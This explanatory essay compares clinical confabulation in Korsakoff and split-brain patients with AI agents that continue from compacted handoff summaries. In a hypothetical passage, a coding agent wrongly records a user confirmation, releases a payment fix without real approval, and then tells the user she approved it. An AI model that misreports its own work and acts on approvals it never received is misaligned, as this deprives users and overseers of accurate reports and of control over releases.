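# Clinical confabulation, the left-hemisphere interpreter and the self-narratives of AI agents

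## What confabulation, self-narratives and handoff summaries are

Confabulation is a false or ungrounded report that someone makes without intending to deceive and without noticing that it lacks grounds. Neurologists first described it in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder in which patients may give fluent, sincere accounts of things they never did. Philosophers and psychologists now also use the word when healthy people explain a choice with reasons that had no part in it. A similar problem has recently appeared in AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a language model repeatedly. Such an agent periodically loses the text of its earlier work and continues from a summary, which may describe something that never happened.

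### False reports made sincerely

*Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, who has a poor memory for his own life because of damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly reports that he is married and has four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months. He has been married for thirty years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. The wrong length of marriage is a primary confabulation, and the adoption story he gives to defend it is a secondary one.

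Henry believes what he says, so he is not lying. A liar believes his statement is false and wants the hearer to accept it anyway. Henry is closer to guessing, because he fills the gap with something plausible given the rest of what he knows, but a guesser knows that he is guessing and can say so. Ordinary forgetting is also different, because it leaves a gap that the person can report. Amnesia alone does not even seem to be enough to produce confabulation, which apparently also requires some working machinery in the brain. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) point out in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* that patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain are deeply amnesic but do not confabulate.

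The definition includes the words "or ungrounded" because a confabulation can be true, though many people would expect it to be false. Suppose the process that led Henry to say "four months" had instead led him to say "thirty years". His answer would be true, but it would be ungrounded, because it would have no better connection with his wedding than the false one had. A report is grounded when the event or state it describes produced the report and the report depends on it. Some clinical definitions exclude true confabulations; an early one, by the psychologist George Talland, refers to a "false verbal statement about facts". *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on the theory of memory, argues that falsity does not belong in the definition, because the same process can produce a true representation or a false one.

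People can also confabulate about their reasons, even with no gap in memory. In an example from the essay *Confabulation*, a member of a hiring panel recommends Tim over Arya and explains that Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience. In fact, the two candidates are equal on both counts, and the panel member preferred Tim because of a negative association with Arya's ethnicity and appearance. The panel member remembers the interviews well but doesn't know what caused the preference.

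### Korsakoff's syndrome and split-brain surgery

Korsakoff's syndrome is a chronic condition caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). StatPearls (2025), a medical reference work, lists long-term alcohol abuse as the most common cause, because alcohol hinders the absorption of thiamine and its storage in the liver. The deficiency damages several parts of the brain, including the mammillary bodies and part of the thalamus. Patients then learn very little new information and lose much of their memory of the past.

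Patients' confabulations are usually unremarkable. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a woman, CA, whose doctor asked how her disease had begun. She answered that she had a bad sore throat, could not go to school, and her mother called the doctor. Only a listener who knows that CA is 67 and has Korsakoff's syndrome would recognise the error. Her confabulation was provoked, meaning that it came in answer to a question, whereas a spontaneous confabulation comes unprompted. Patients sometimes act on their confabulations. Another patient in the same article, MB, tried to leave the hospital because, he said, a taxi was waiting for him downstairs. One explanation of such behaviour is a failure of what the neurologist Armin Schnider calls reality filtering, an early brain process that marks a memory as not belonging to the present situation.

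In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main link between the brain's two hemispheres, to relieve epilepsy that drugs could not control. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of a complete cut with a patient whose speech areas are in the left hemisphere. An experimenter shows "hot" on the left of the visual field, which projects to the right hemisphere, and "dog" on the right, which projects to the left hemisphere. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, draws a fire.

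Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients mostly behave like anyone else and report feeling unchanged, according to *Split-Brain*, a review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020). The review leaves open whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. These patients matter here because the speaking hemisphere may have to explain something it did not start. Michael Gazzaniga, who has studied them since the 1960s, calls the process that supplies the explanation "the interpreter".

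### Self-narratives and personal identity

A self-narrative is the account an agent gives of its own past, reasons and commitments, and uses to guide its actions. It need not be a polished life story. A woman who turns down an invitation because she promised last week to visit her sister is acting on a small part of her self-narrative.

Philosophers who write about personal identity have mostly asked what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another. On the usual reading, John Locke answered that a person is whoever did the things that he or she now remembers. His successors widened the link from memory to overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. Marya Schechtman calls their question the reidentification question and distinguishes it from the characterization question, which asks what makes a particular action, experience or trait properly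 someone's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) gives the narrative answer to the second question: an action or experience belongs to a person by being correctly incorporated into the story that person tells of his or her life.

This view rests on the idea that a life in which experiences merely follow one another has only a passive unity. By relating the events to one another, people make them intelligible as parts of one life, and so gain a reason to answer for their past and care about their future. A narrative is supposed to help make someone the same person over time in this sense, more than in the sense of reidentification, which is about whether a person at one time is the same individual as a person at another.

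The encyclopedia's entry also raises two objections. First, a narrative seems to need a subject who already persists and can gather up the experiences, so it may presuppose the sameness that reidentification is about. Second, some narratives are wrong. If they have to be corrected against the facts, perhaps the facts already unified the life and the narrative only describes the result. Schechtman's reality constraint, which requires a self-narrative to broadly cohere with the facts, is an attempt to answer the second objection.

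Bortolotti and her co-authors argue that confabulation, in which distorted reports fill gaps in a patient's memory, damages the patient's ability to construct a reliable autobiography but also adds to their sense of competence and self-confidence. A story can apparently serve some of the purposes of a self-narrative even when it is a very inaccurate record.

### How an AI agent comes to depend on a summary

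A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns another. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding program sends it again. The context window is the largest input the model can take in one call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an application that calls the model, executes the actions the model requests, adds the results to its stored state and calls the model again.

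Their worked example uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to fix an error in a file named main.py. On the first call, the model requests the file's contents, and the program fetches them. The second call includes everything so far, and the model locates the fault on line 42 and requests a patch. On the third call, it requests a test run, whose output is so long that the accumulated text exceeds the limit. The program then has to shorten the history before a fourth call. If it drops the test results, the model may never repair the problems they exposed, and if it drops the decision about the patch, the model may lose track of the fix it had already chosen.

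Compaction replaces an agent's earlier history with a shorter text. It often begins before the context window is full, partly because models reason less well as their input grows. Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish selection methods, which keep some items from the history and delete the rest, from generation methods, which write a new text that may contain words found nowhere in the original. Codex has the model write a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first tries measures that take less compute, such as compressing long tool outputs, and then also has the model write a summary. The distinction matters here because only generation can add an event that isn't in the history, though pure selection can still mislead by leaving things out.

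The full transcript usually still exists in storage, but condensing it again for every query would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, condensing a history of 800,000 tokens into a summary of 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for the writing alone. Most deployed agents therefore carry the shortened text forward, and the next compaction works on material that already includes the last summary.

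A handoff summary is text written at compaction or at the end of a session, from which the agent or a successor continues. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) studies a set-up in which the model receives its fixed instructions, the new summary and the most recent interaction word for word after each compaction. The summary is the agent's only record of everything in between, and the agent treats its entries as established in later steps. Min and Chen also observe that models are commonly instructed to include decisions and next steps in these summaries as well as events. Findings from tools therefore end up beside the summarizing model's inferences, often without provenance, a record of where each came from.

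### An exchange that never took place

Suppose a coding agent repairs a fault in a payment program. The context window fills, and the handoff summary includes the line "I confirmed the fix with the user." No such exchange took place, because the user has been away since she made her request that morning. The model reads the summary and finds nothing left to check, so the agent releases the repair. When the user returns and asks why nobody consulted her, the agent replies that she approved it.

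The original request, the patch and the release are all real, but the confirmation is not, and nothing in the agent's context shows this. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026), a proposal for evaluating persistent agents, treats an agent that claims a personal memory absent from its recorded history as claiming an experience it never had. That standard is sensible, but compaction leaves two histories, the transcript and the summary the agent works from, and the confirmation appears only in the summary.

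*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes the overflow of a context window as a failure of identity, and draws on neurological cases of memory disorder to explain why. It focuses on cases where the agent has lost the history it shared with the user. The agent in the payment example, by contrast, has a history, acts consistently with it and can cite it when challenged. The question is how poorly grounded such an account can be and still support the agent's identity over time. One false line about a confirmation may not undermine that identity, but a summary in which none of the commitments could be traced to an actual event presumably would.

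To compare this agent with the patients, it helps to break the route from gap to action into stages:

1. Information is missing, such as the length of Henry's marriage or the cause of a movement of the left hand.
2. Some process generates an account that fits what remains.
3. A check on the account stops it or lets it through.
4. The person or agent asserts the account with confidence.
5. The account goes into storage, whether in a brain or in a file.
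6. The person, the agent or a successor uses it later.

These stages can differ from case to case. The model call that writes a handoff summary normally has the transcript in its input, so the information is still available when the model writes a false line. The program drops the transcript just afterwards, which makes any later check harder. Storage also differs. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome learns little new information and may well forget his own confabulation by the next day, whereas a sentence in a summary stays unchanged until something overwrites it.

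Each of these is a limiting case of self-narration, an extreme that shows which part of the normal activity has been lost. A healthy person telling her own story has memories, some access to her reasons, a sense of which memories bear on the present, and other people to correct her. Korsakoff's syndrome takes away much of the memory and, in patients who confabulate, seems to disturb the sense of which memories bear on the present. Split-brain surgery can cut the speaking hemisphere off from the cause of an action while leaving the patient able to talk about the action. Compaction can remove everything except the story. Calling all three limiting cases doesn't imply that they share a mechanism.

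Dalla Barba and La Corte report that people who have lost the hippocampus on both sides can still learn facts about their past, even an entire biography, though they have no experience of remembering any of it. An agent reading a handoff summary learns about its past more as these patients do than as Henry does. But like Henry, it may have the wrong biography, and if so, it will give the wrong version when someone asks.

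## How Korsakoff patients come to believe false memories

Everyone sometimes remembers something false, but most people notice, or at least doubt it, before they act on it. Patients who confabulate apparently lack whatever makes this possible, and researchers disagree about what that is. Some point to an early brain signal that separates memories from the present situation. Others point to deliberate checking of what comes to mind, a person's sense of their own place in time, or the wish for a happier life.

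Korsakoff's syndrome follows untreated Wernicke encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by a lack of thiamine. *Social cognition in Korsakoff's syndrome*, a meta-analysis, cites an estimate that 56% to 84% of people with alcohol use disorder who develop Wernicke encephalopathy go on to develop Korsakoff's. Other conditions also lead to confabulation. According to *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013), most reported cases of confabulation that patients act on now follow a burst aneurysm near the frontal lobes, a head injury or encephalitis. Schnider argues that the location of the damage matters, whatever its cause. If he is right, studies of these other patients also help to explain Korsakoff's syndrome, but some of the evidence depends on this assumption.

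### What patients say and do

The neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked and spontaneous. In *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2020) describe two patients with Alzheimer's disease whose cases suggest that spontaneous confabulation can occur without the provoked kind. A.G., an office worker in his late fifties, told his doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could spend time with a lover. Later he was certain that his sister was stealing from his house. Yet he correctly answered all 165 questions in the Confabulation Battery, which covers the patient's own life and general knowledge. A.R., a housewife in her late seventies, told of journeys she had never made and also gave false answers to five of the questions. A.G.'s case is less clear than it could be, because his suspicions about his wife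 and sister look a lot like delusions. Belli and colleagues considered that explanation and rejected it, partly because he seemed worried rather than jealous or angry.

Dalla Barba and La Corte object that many confabulations fit neither of Kopelman's categories. Schnider uses four, which *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, a philosophical paper, sets out:

- Intrusions are occasional distortions in memory tests, such as a detail that a patient adds when retelling a story.
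- Momentary confabulations are false but plausible statements that come up in conversation, or in another situation that invites a comment.
- Fantastic confabulations have no basis in reality and make no sense.
- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation is a whole syndrome, in which patients have amnesia, are disoriented and act on what they say.

Two of Schnider's patients had the full syndrome. One was a retired psychiatrist who had come to his clinic after an aneurysm burst. She was convinced that she worked there, and she repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. The other was a young lawyer with encephalitis who searched desperately for her files because she believed the court was expecting her. Although both were being treated in a hospital, neither concluded that she was a patient. Their false ideas fit their real professions, and Schnider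 says that patients' false ideas mostly go back to real experiences, usually habits.

Dalla Barba and La Corte base their classification on this. In their studies, most confabulations, whether provoked or spontaneous, were what they call habits confabulations, in which the patient recalls something he did repeatedly as a single event with its own time and place. A retired man who took the same bus to work for thirty years might say that he took it this morning. Bizarre or fantastic confabulations made up less than 5% of the total.

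That figure is based on counting confabulations, and counting patients gives a different result. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) studied 20 patients, 12 of whom produced at least some fantastic confabulations, such as the claim that the hospital was an art exhibition. The two findings are compatible if many patients occasionally say something fantastic. Misplaced habits also don't explain every ordinary confabulation, since Belli and colleagues could classify only two of A.R.'s five false answers as habits.

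### Why the story itself gives nothing away

Most confabulations sound like ordinary memories because they draw on ordinary life. Dalla Barba and La Corte show this by comparing the answer of CA, the 67-year-old who said that a sore throat had kept her from school, with that of another patient, CD. Asked how her disease began, CD said that she woke one morning with a strong headache, started vomiting and couldn't keep her eyes open. Both answers are plausible and about equally detailed, but only CD's is true. She was 33 and had herpes meningitis, which commonly begins this way.

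While waiting for a brain scan, one patient, MG, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day with a friend who was being admitted to the neurology department. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and had sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing. There was no friend, but there was a neurologist, and MG did have neurological problems and was waiting for a scan. His story even explained why a visitor would need one.

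Information from elsewhere, such as a date of birth or the name on an admission form, exposes CA and MG. Studying the report more closely would not have helped, because nothing in it shows where it came from. The patient is in a similar position when he has only the memory to go on and it feels like any other.

### Do patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment?

A popular explanation is that patients make something up to avoid the embarrassment of admitting they don't know. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a systematic review, traces this explanation to Karl Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated "confabulation of embarrassment" from a spontaneous, dream-like kind. In confabulation of embarrassment, patients fill gaps in their memory with real memories from other times. Later writers called much the same thing momentary confabulation, and Kopelman then renamed it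 provoked confabulation.

If embarrassment were the cause, patients should be reluctant to admit that they don't know an answer. Researchers can test this with questions to which the right answer is "I don't know". Triviño and colleagues, for example, asked patients what they did on 13 March 1985, who won the World Cup in 1977 (a year without one) and what the invented word "adikapo" means. The Confabulation Battery includes 30 such questions, half of them about the patient's own life, and both of Belli's patients answered all 30 correctly. So A.R. could admit that she didn't know what happened on a remote date, yet she still told her doctors about journeys she had never made.

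This evidence comes from only two patients, neither of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome, and other patients have responded differently. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, C, who confabulated unusually often on these questions about his own past, and an earlier patient, AB, had shown a similar pattern. So only some confabulating patients say "I don't know" when they should. But C's answers don't establish that he was embarrassed. If someone asks a patient about a day in 1985 and he recalls an old routine that feels like a memory of that day, he has an answer and sees no gap to be ashamed of.

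A memory test in the trial by Triviño and colleagues provides better evidence against the embarrassment explanation. Before any treatment, their patients tried to recall 36 items twice, once immediately and once after a delay, and were free to say nothing. Although these patients confabulated every day or nearly so, they left more than a third of the 72 possible responses blank, an average of 26 in one group and 29 or 30 in the other. Embarrassment also explains little about spontaneous confabulations. Nobody had asked the retired psychiatrist a question when she left her therapy session to see patients, and leaving would have done little to spare her embarrassment.

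The idea may still explain part of what patients say under questioning. When doctors pointed out problems with A.R.'s journeys, she gave explanations, including for the lack of photographs. These are secondary confabulations, like Henry's adopted children, and the pressure to defend a claim seems a likely cause. Among patients in the trial who waited three weeks for treatment, blank responses fell from 29.5 to 19.2 on average while confabulations rose from 29.9 to 35.5, and correct answers hardly changed. False answers seem to have replaced blanks, and in that sense they filled gaps, but the trial didn't test why.

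### Schnider's two-run picture task

Schnider's explanation starts from the observation that patients such as the psychiatrist treat memories unrelated to the present as if they applied to it. His group developed a task to measure this, with at least two runs that use the same pictures.

In the first run, the subject sees a long series of pictures, some of them repeated, and says for each one whether it has already appeared. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016) describes a version given to healthy people, in which each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds and a repeat came after 8 to 16 other pictures. The subject needs to take in the pictures and recognise them, but he can rely on familiarity alone, because any picture that looks familiar must have appeared a moment ago.

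The second run shows the same pictures in a different order, and the subject again has to say which ones have already appeared in the current run. Now every picture looks familiar. If one shows a lighthouse, for example, the right answer is "no" the first time it appears in the second run, even though the subject saw it in the first. To answer correctly, he has to sense whether the picture is familiar from this run or only from the one before.

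Healthy people find this surprisingly easy. Liverani's subjects were right about 96% of the time when a picture first appeared in the second run. Patients with amnesia who don't confabulate may do badly, but they have similar difficulty with both runs. In patients who confabulate and act on it, however, false positives rise sharply in the second run, meaning that they say "yes" to pictures like the lighthouse the first time they see them in that run. This happened even when their break between runs lasted 30 to 60 minutes, compared with about a minute for healthy subjects.

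To make this error, a patient must retain some trace of the first run and mistake it for part of the current one. Poor memory alone can't explain the error, because a patient who had completely forgotten the first run would find the lighthouse new and correctly say "no". The psychiatrist, whose memories of seeing patients were real, may likewise have mistaken them for part of the present.

The more a patient's false positives increased on the task, the more wrong answers he gave about the date, the place and his situation. Schnider's group also found that a recovering patient's improvement on the task predicted when he would become oriented again and stop confabulating and acting on his confabulations. This doesn't prove that the task measures the cause, because general healing of the brain could in principle restore several abilities at about the same time. But the link held patient by patient,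 and the non-confabulating amnesics show that the task doesn't just measure severe memory loss.

### A signal before recognition

To find out when the brain makes the distinction, Schnider's group recorded electrical activity from the scalps of healthy people doing a similar task. In the first run, responses to new and repeated pictures differed about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. In the second run, patients fail on the pictures appearing for the first time in that run. In healthy people, the response to these pictures differed earlier, at 200 to 300 milliseconds, when it lacked a negative electrical potential over the front of the head that all the other pictures evoked.

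Schnider concludes that reality filtering happens before a person recognises exactly what they are remembering. By the time a thought is conscious, it already feels as if it belongs to the present or not. This would explain why patients are so sure of themselves, since they never had any doubt to overcome. However, the recordings come from healthy people, and Schnider calls his account of what goes wrong in patients hypothetical.

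Schnider also proposes an origin for the filter. Animals that have learned to expect a reward after a cue stop responding once the reward no longer comes, which psychologists call extinction. In monkeys, damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye sockets, specifically impairs extinction, and the region contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider suggests that the human brain uses the same signal to mark a memory as irrelevant to the present. The psychiatrist kept expecting patients and going to look for them, even though none ever turned up.

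His group tested this by asking amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching when it changed, especially if they were more disoriented. A drug experiment also supports the idea. Dopamine is involved in learning from rewards, and healthy people made more false positives on a hard version of the picture task after taking L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, than after risperidone, which blocks it. Because the experimenters controlled which drug people took, this is stronger evidence of causation than most of the patient evidence, which is correlational.

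In Schnider's model, the brain stores a thought again when it comes to mind, normally with some mark of whether it concerned reality. Without the filter, the brain stores a mere thought as if it were an experience. Schnider reports that confabulating patients may remember events they had only talked about as if they had lived through them. Patients with severe amnesia presumably forget much of what they say, but some of their confabulations can apparently survive in memory and supply material for new ones.

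Something similar happens in Alzheimer's disease. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (El Haj, Colombel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which patients heard statements such as "fold this paper" and sometimes performed or imagined the action. In a second session they imagined some of these actions. Afterwards they were more likely to remember wrongly that they had performed them.

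### Failed monitoring and executive deficits

Another group of explanations attributes confabulation to faults in how patients search memory and check the results. A healthy person asked where he spent last weekend might first think of his sister's house, then remember that she was abroad and try again. According to the strategic retrieval account, developed by a group in Toronto, confabulating patients fail at one of two points. Either an early process makes the wrong memory feel right, or a later check fails to reject it.

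This account of the early failure is quite close to Schnider's, and the main disagreement is over the later check. Schnider points to tasks in which people have to say where or when they encountered something. These tasks need conscious effort and mainly engage a different part of the frontal lobes, and performance on them does not predict who will act on confabulations. He concludes that knowing which past episode a memory comes from is a separate ability from sensing that the memory doesn't belong to the present. His argument is fairly convincing for patients like the psychiatrist. It applies less well to patients who give one false answer in an interview and don't act on it, and source confusion may well account for some of those answers.

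A broader account holds that confabulation results when executive functions, such as planning, switching between tasks and suppressing a response, fail in someone who also has amnesia. C, the Korsakoff patient who confabulated about remote dates, fits this account because he was severely impaired at producing words that begin with a given letter and at sorting cards by a changing rule. A.R. fits it badly, since her test results were mostly normal when she first came to the clinic, even though she was already telling of her journeys. In the trial by Triviño and colleagues, confabulations fell steeply after treatment, but scores on the executive tests did not change significantly. A general executive deficit may worsen confabulation, but it doesn't appear to be the main cause.

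### Disturbed temporal consciousness

Dalla Barba and La Corte think confabulation isn't primarily a fault of memory. They distinguish knowing consciousness, through which people are aware of impersonal facts, from temporal consciousness, through which they experience a past, present and future as their own. Patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides have only knowing consciousness. They can learn their own biography without remembering any of it.

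They argue that temporal consciousness is normally directed at unique things, such as the pen I bought last week, while knowing consciousness is directed at things as members of a class, such as pens in general. On this account, temporal consciousness still operates in confabulation but malfunctions, so the patient experiences something general as unique. This would explain habits confabulations, in which patients remember a morning routine they repeated for years as what happened this morning. If the account is right, patients should also confabulate about more than the past. In 20 patients with various kinds of brain damage, researchers found confabulations about the past, the present and the personal future, such as plans to go to work the next day by people who no longer had a job.

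Reality filtering predicts this too, because without the filter any thought, including a plan, seems to refer to the present. El Haj and colleagues cite a study in which staff ratings of spontaneous confabulation in Alzheimer's patients correlated with the patients' orientation in time, and they note that the result fits both theories. The theories are hard to tell apart with evidence like this, but reality filtering has the advantage of a task on which confabulating patients perform differently from other amnesics.

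A poor sense of time is also common in severe amnesia generally. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* notes that clinicians have described people with severe amnesia as "stuck in time" because they have trouble both remembering their past and imagining themselves in the future. Dalla Barba and La Corte can accommodate this, since they hold that hippocampal amnesia abolishes temporal consciousness while confabulation distorts it. But unless they can independently distinguish a lost sense of personal time from a distorted one, the only evidence of distortion will be the presence of confabulation.

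Schnider's group looked for a more basic problem with time. Patients who confused reality were poor at telling apart intervals of 0.2 to 3 seconds. But people with damage to the basal ganglia or the cerebellum can have similar difficulties without confusing reality, and Schnider says the significance of the finding is unclear.

### Do patients remember a happier life?

On the motivational account, amnesia lets a patient's wishes influence what they recall. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues proposed this after observing that confabulations had a positive emotional bias. Pleasant false memories would understandably appeal to someone in hospital with a serious brain injury.

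Liverani and colleagues, who include Schnider, reasoned that if this also applied to patients who act on their confabulations, pleasant material should affect reality filtering. They gave the two-run task to 19 healthy people, using equal numbers of neutral and positive pictures. Subjects were slower and slightly less accurate with the positive pictures, and their brain responses to them differed, but the filtering signal appeared to the same degree for both kinds.

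This test is limited, because I would not expect pleasant photographs of landscapes or animals to affect a healthy subject the way a lost career affects a patient. It suggests that the filter doesn't let memories through because they are pleasant, but wishes could easily still affect which memories come up in the first place. Liverani and colleagues also point out that patients who act on their confabulations typically think they have business meetings or family obligations, which are not obviously happy fantasies. In *My life story* (2025), Korsakoff patients easily retrieved specific memories that they considered important to who they were, and these mainly concerned negative events and unresolved conflicts. Those memories may not have been confabulations, but they don't suggest that Korsakoff patients generally remember their past as happier than it was.

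### Where the damage lies

Schnider writes that every patient described so far with the full syndrome and a well-defined lesion had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or to a region directly connected with it. He leaves out patients with dementia or acute confusion. Dalla Barba and La Corte, who include all kinds of confabulation, list more than 20 damaged regions and deny that confabulation has a specific site. Part of this disagreement is about which patients to include.

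*Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* offers a way to reconcile the two. The study took 25 lesion locations from published cases and used brain scans from 1,000 people to find which other regions each location is functionally connected to. All 25 were connected to the mammillary bodies, which Korsakoff's syndrome damages. They were also more strongly connected to the orbitofrontal cortex than lesions that cause amnesia are. So damage in different places might disturb the same network.

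A paper published in January 2026 questioned the method's validity because it produces similar maps for conditions that have little to do with one another (Askham, 2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). The method's critics attribute the similarity to how researchers process the data, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. Researchers are still debating how much the maps overlap. The confabulation study did compare its lesions with those behind amnesia, delusions and various other symptoms, which counts in its favour, but I'd want to see the result survive a reanalysis before relying on it.

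Researchers disagree more sharply about the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that a patient needs at least part of it, on at least one side, to confabulate. They cite a review of 79 cases, none with a hippocampal lesion, and 28 further patients whose hippocampi were normal. In their model, the hippocampus makes temporal consciousness possible and generates confabulations when damage elsewhere distorts its work, so a patient without one has no sense of a personal past to confabulate about.

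Schnider denies this. He says that hippocampal damage is often absent in these patients but can also be maximal, and that neither extensive damage nor extremely severe amnesia protects against confabulation. The reports he cites include the one about the young lawyer. Two years later, Dalla Barba and La Corte still called it uncontroversial that patients with complete hippocampal damage on both sides don't confabulate.

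The 107 cases show that people who confabulate usually have a working hippocampus, but they can't establish that confabulation requires one, especially if its common causes, such as aneurysms near the frontal lobes, tend to spare the hippocampus. One well-documented patient who confabulated with no hippocampus left on either side would refute the claim that it is required. Whether such a patient exists depends on whether the damage Schnider calls "maximal" counts as complete by the standard of the 107-case study.

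### Can patients be corrected?

Relatives who argue with a confabulating patient usually fail to change the patient's mind. Before 2017, Triviño and colleagues knew of only two attempts at treatment, each with a single patient, which took 51 and 76 sessions over three months. They designed a shorter treatment and tried it on 20 patients at a hospital in Granada. All the patients had been confabulating for at least three months and had acted on their confabulations. Ten received the treatment immediately, and ten waited three weeks first.

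Treatment took nine sessions over three weeks. In each session the patient studied 12 items, such as pictures of objects, pieces of news or photographs from his own life. He tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist pointed out every error and showed him the original material again so that he had no reason to doubt the correction. She also told him to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

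The researchers measured the effect with different material and without feedback:

| Average number of responses | Treated patients, before | Treated patients, after | Waiting patients, before | Waiting patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct responses | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No response | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Five of the waiting patients then also had the treatment, and averaged 11.0 confabulations afterwards. The improvement also seems to have carried over into daily life. Before treatment, all ten patients in the first treatment group acted on their confabulations. Afterwards only one still did, about once a week or less. Families reported fewer arguments.

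These are large effects, but the trial was small. The researchers assigned patients to groups in sequence, and later by where they lived, instead of at random. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the waiting patients got no alternative therapy, so some of the benefit could have come from regular attention. The researchers also looked at the results after six patients per group before recruiting the rest. There is little evidence that the improvement lasts. Three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations three months later, and the researchers tested one patient after nine months and one after eighteen.

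After treatment, patients remembered more and were no more often silent, even though the therapist had told them to stay silent when unsure. Triviño and colleagues argue that nine sessions could hardly have rebuilt abilities that the injury had destroyed, so the patients' capacity to check their memories was probably intact all along but unused. A confabulation feels right and nothing competes with it, so the patient doesn't start to check it. That fits the kind of early failure Schnider describes, but it also means that a later check can make up for the failure once the patient learns to use one. The researchers didn't give their patients the two-run task, so treatment may have restored the early filter instead.

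Correction had advantages in the trial that it rarely has at home. The therapist could show the patient the original picture every time he got it wrong. A daughter who tells her father that he didn't go to work yesterday usually has no such evidence, and he may answer with a secondary confabulation. Triviño and colleagues suspect that patients also trust a therapist more than they trust their relatives, and that occasional, inconclusive challenges can even increase confabulation.

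The trial excluded anyone with a history of alcohol abuse, so none of this has direct support in typical Korsakoff patients. Their severe memory loss may not rule out a lasting benefit from feedback, though, because the patients in Granada also had severe memory problems. Those patients confabulated less even though their scores for learning and recalling word lists did not improve significantly, which suggests that they mainly got better at doubting their memories.

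## How the left hemisphere explains actions it did not start

Unlike the retired psychiatrist who walked out of therapy to see patients, split-brain patients are rarely wrong about their whole situation. They know they are taking part in an experiment, and they can see what their hands have just done. But the half of the brain that controls speech may have no information about why a hand moved. When experimenters have asked for a reason, patients have often given one anyway, apparently without noticing that they had no grounds for it.

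### How a picture reaches only one hemisphere

The left and right halves of the visual field each go first to the hemisphere on the opposite side, as in the test with "hot" and "dog". In an intact brain, the corpus callosum then shares the information between the hemispheres. Covering one eye isn't enough to limit an image to one hemisphere, because each eye sends signals to both.

Roger Sperry first studied the operation in cats and monkeys, and he also cut the crossing of their optic nerves so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. Surgeons treating epilepsy left that crossing intact, so his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga needed another method for human patients. In Gazzaniga's method, the patient kept his eyes still while a picture or word appeared on one side of a screen for about 250 milliseconds, too briefly for eye movements to bring it into the other half of the visual field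 (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020, *A little history goes a long way*).

Most people speak with the left hemisphere, so Gazzaniga's patients could describe an image on the right of the visual field, as he recalled in Scientific American (2002). They could not name an image on the left, but they could point to a matching object with the left hand. An experimenter can therefore get a spoken answer from the left hemisphere and a pointing response from the right.

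Researchers often write as if each hemisphere were a small person who sees things and replies. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) say in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* that this is only a convenience. They use "the left hemisphere" to mean the entire patient minus the disconnected right hemisphere.

One patient, P.S., could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. This let Joseph LeDoux, Gazzaniga and a colleague put written questions to his right hemisphere and have his left hand answer with Scrabble tiles. When they asked who he was, he spelled PAUL, his name. When they asked what job he wanted, he spelled AUTOMOBILE RACE, although he regularly said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman.

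### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The best-known experiment with P.S. used two pictures at once. Marinsek, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, describe the procedure, which is easiest to follow by keeping track of the information on each side:

1. A chicken claw appeared on the right of the screen and a snow scene on the left. The left hemisphere received only the claw, and the right hemisphere only the snow.
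2. The experimenter asked P.S. to point to cards that went with what he had seen. The cards were in plain view, so both hemispheres had information about the options.
3. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow. He could now see both choices, but the left hemisphere still had no information about the snow.
4. The experimenter asked why he had chosen each card. P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

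The first half of this answer is probably correct, since the claw presumably did lead his right hand to the chicken. The second half is wrong, because the snow scene, not a chicken shed, led his left hand to the shovel. Yet he gave both halves together and with the same ease.

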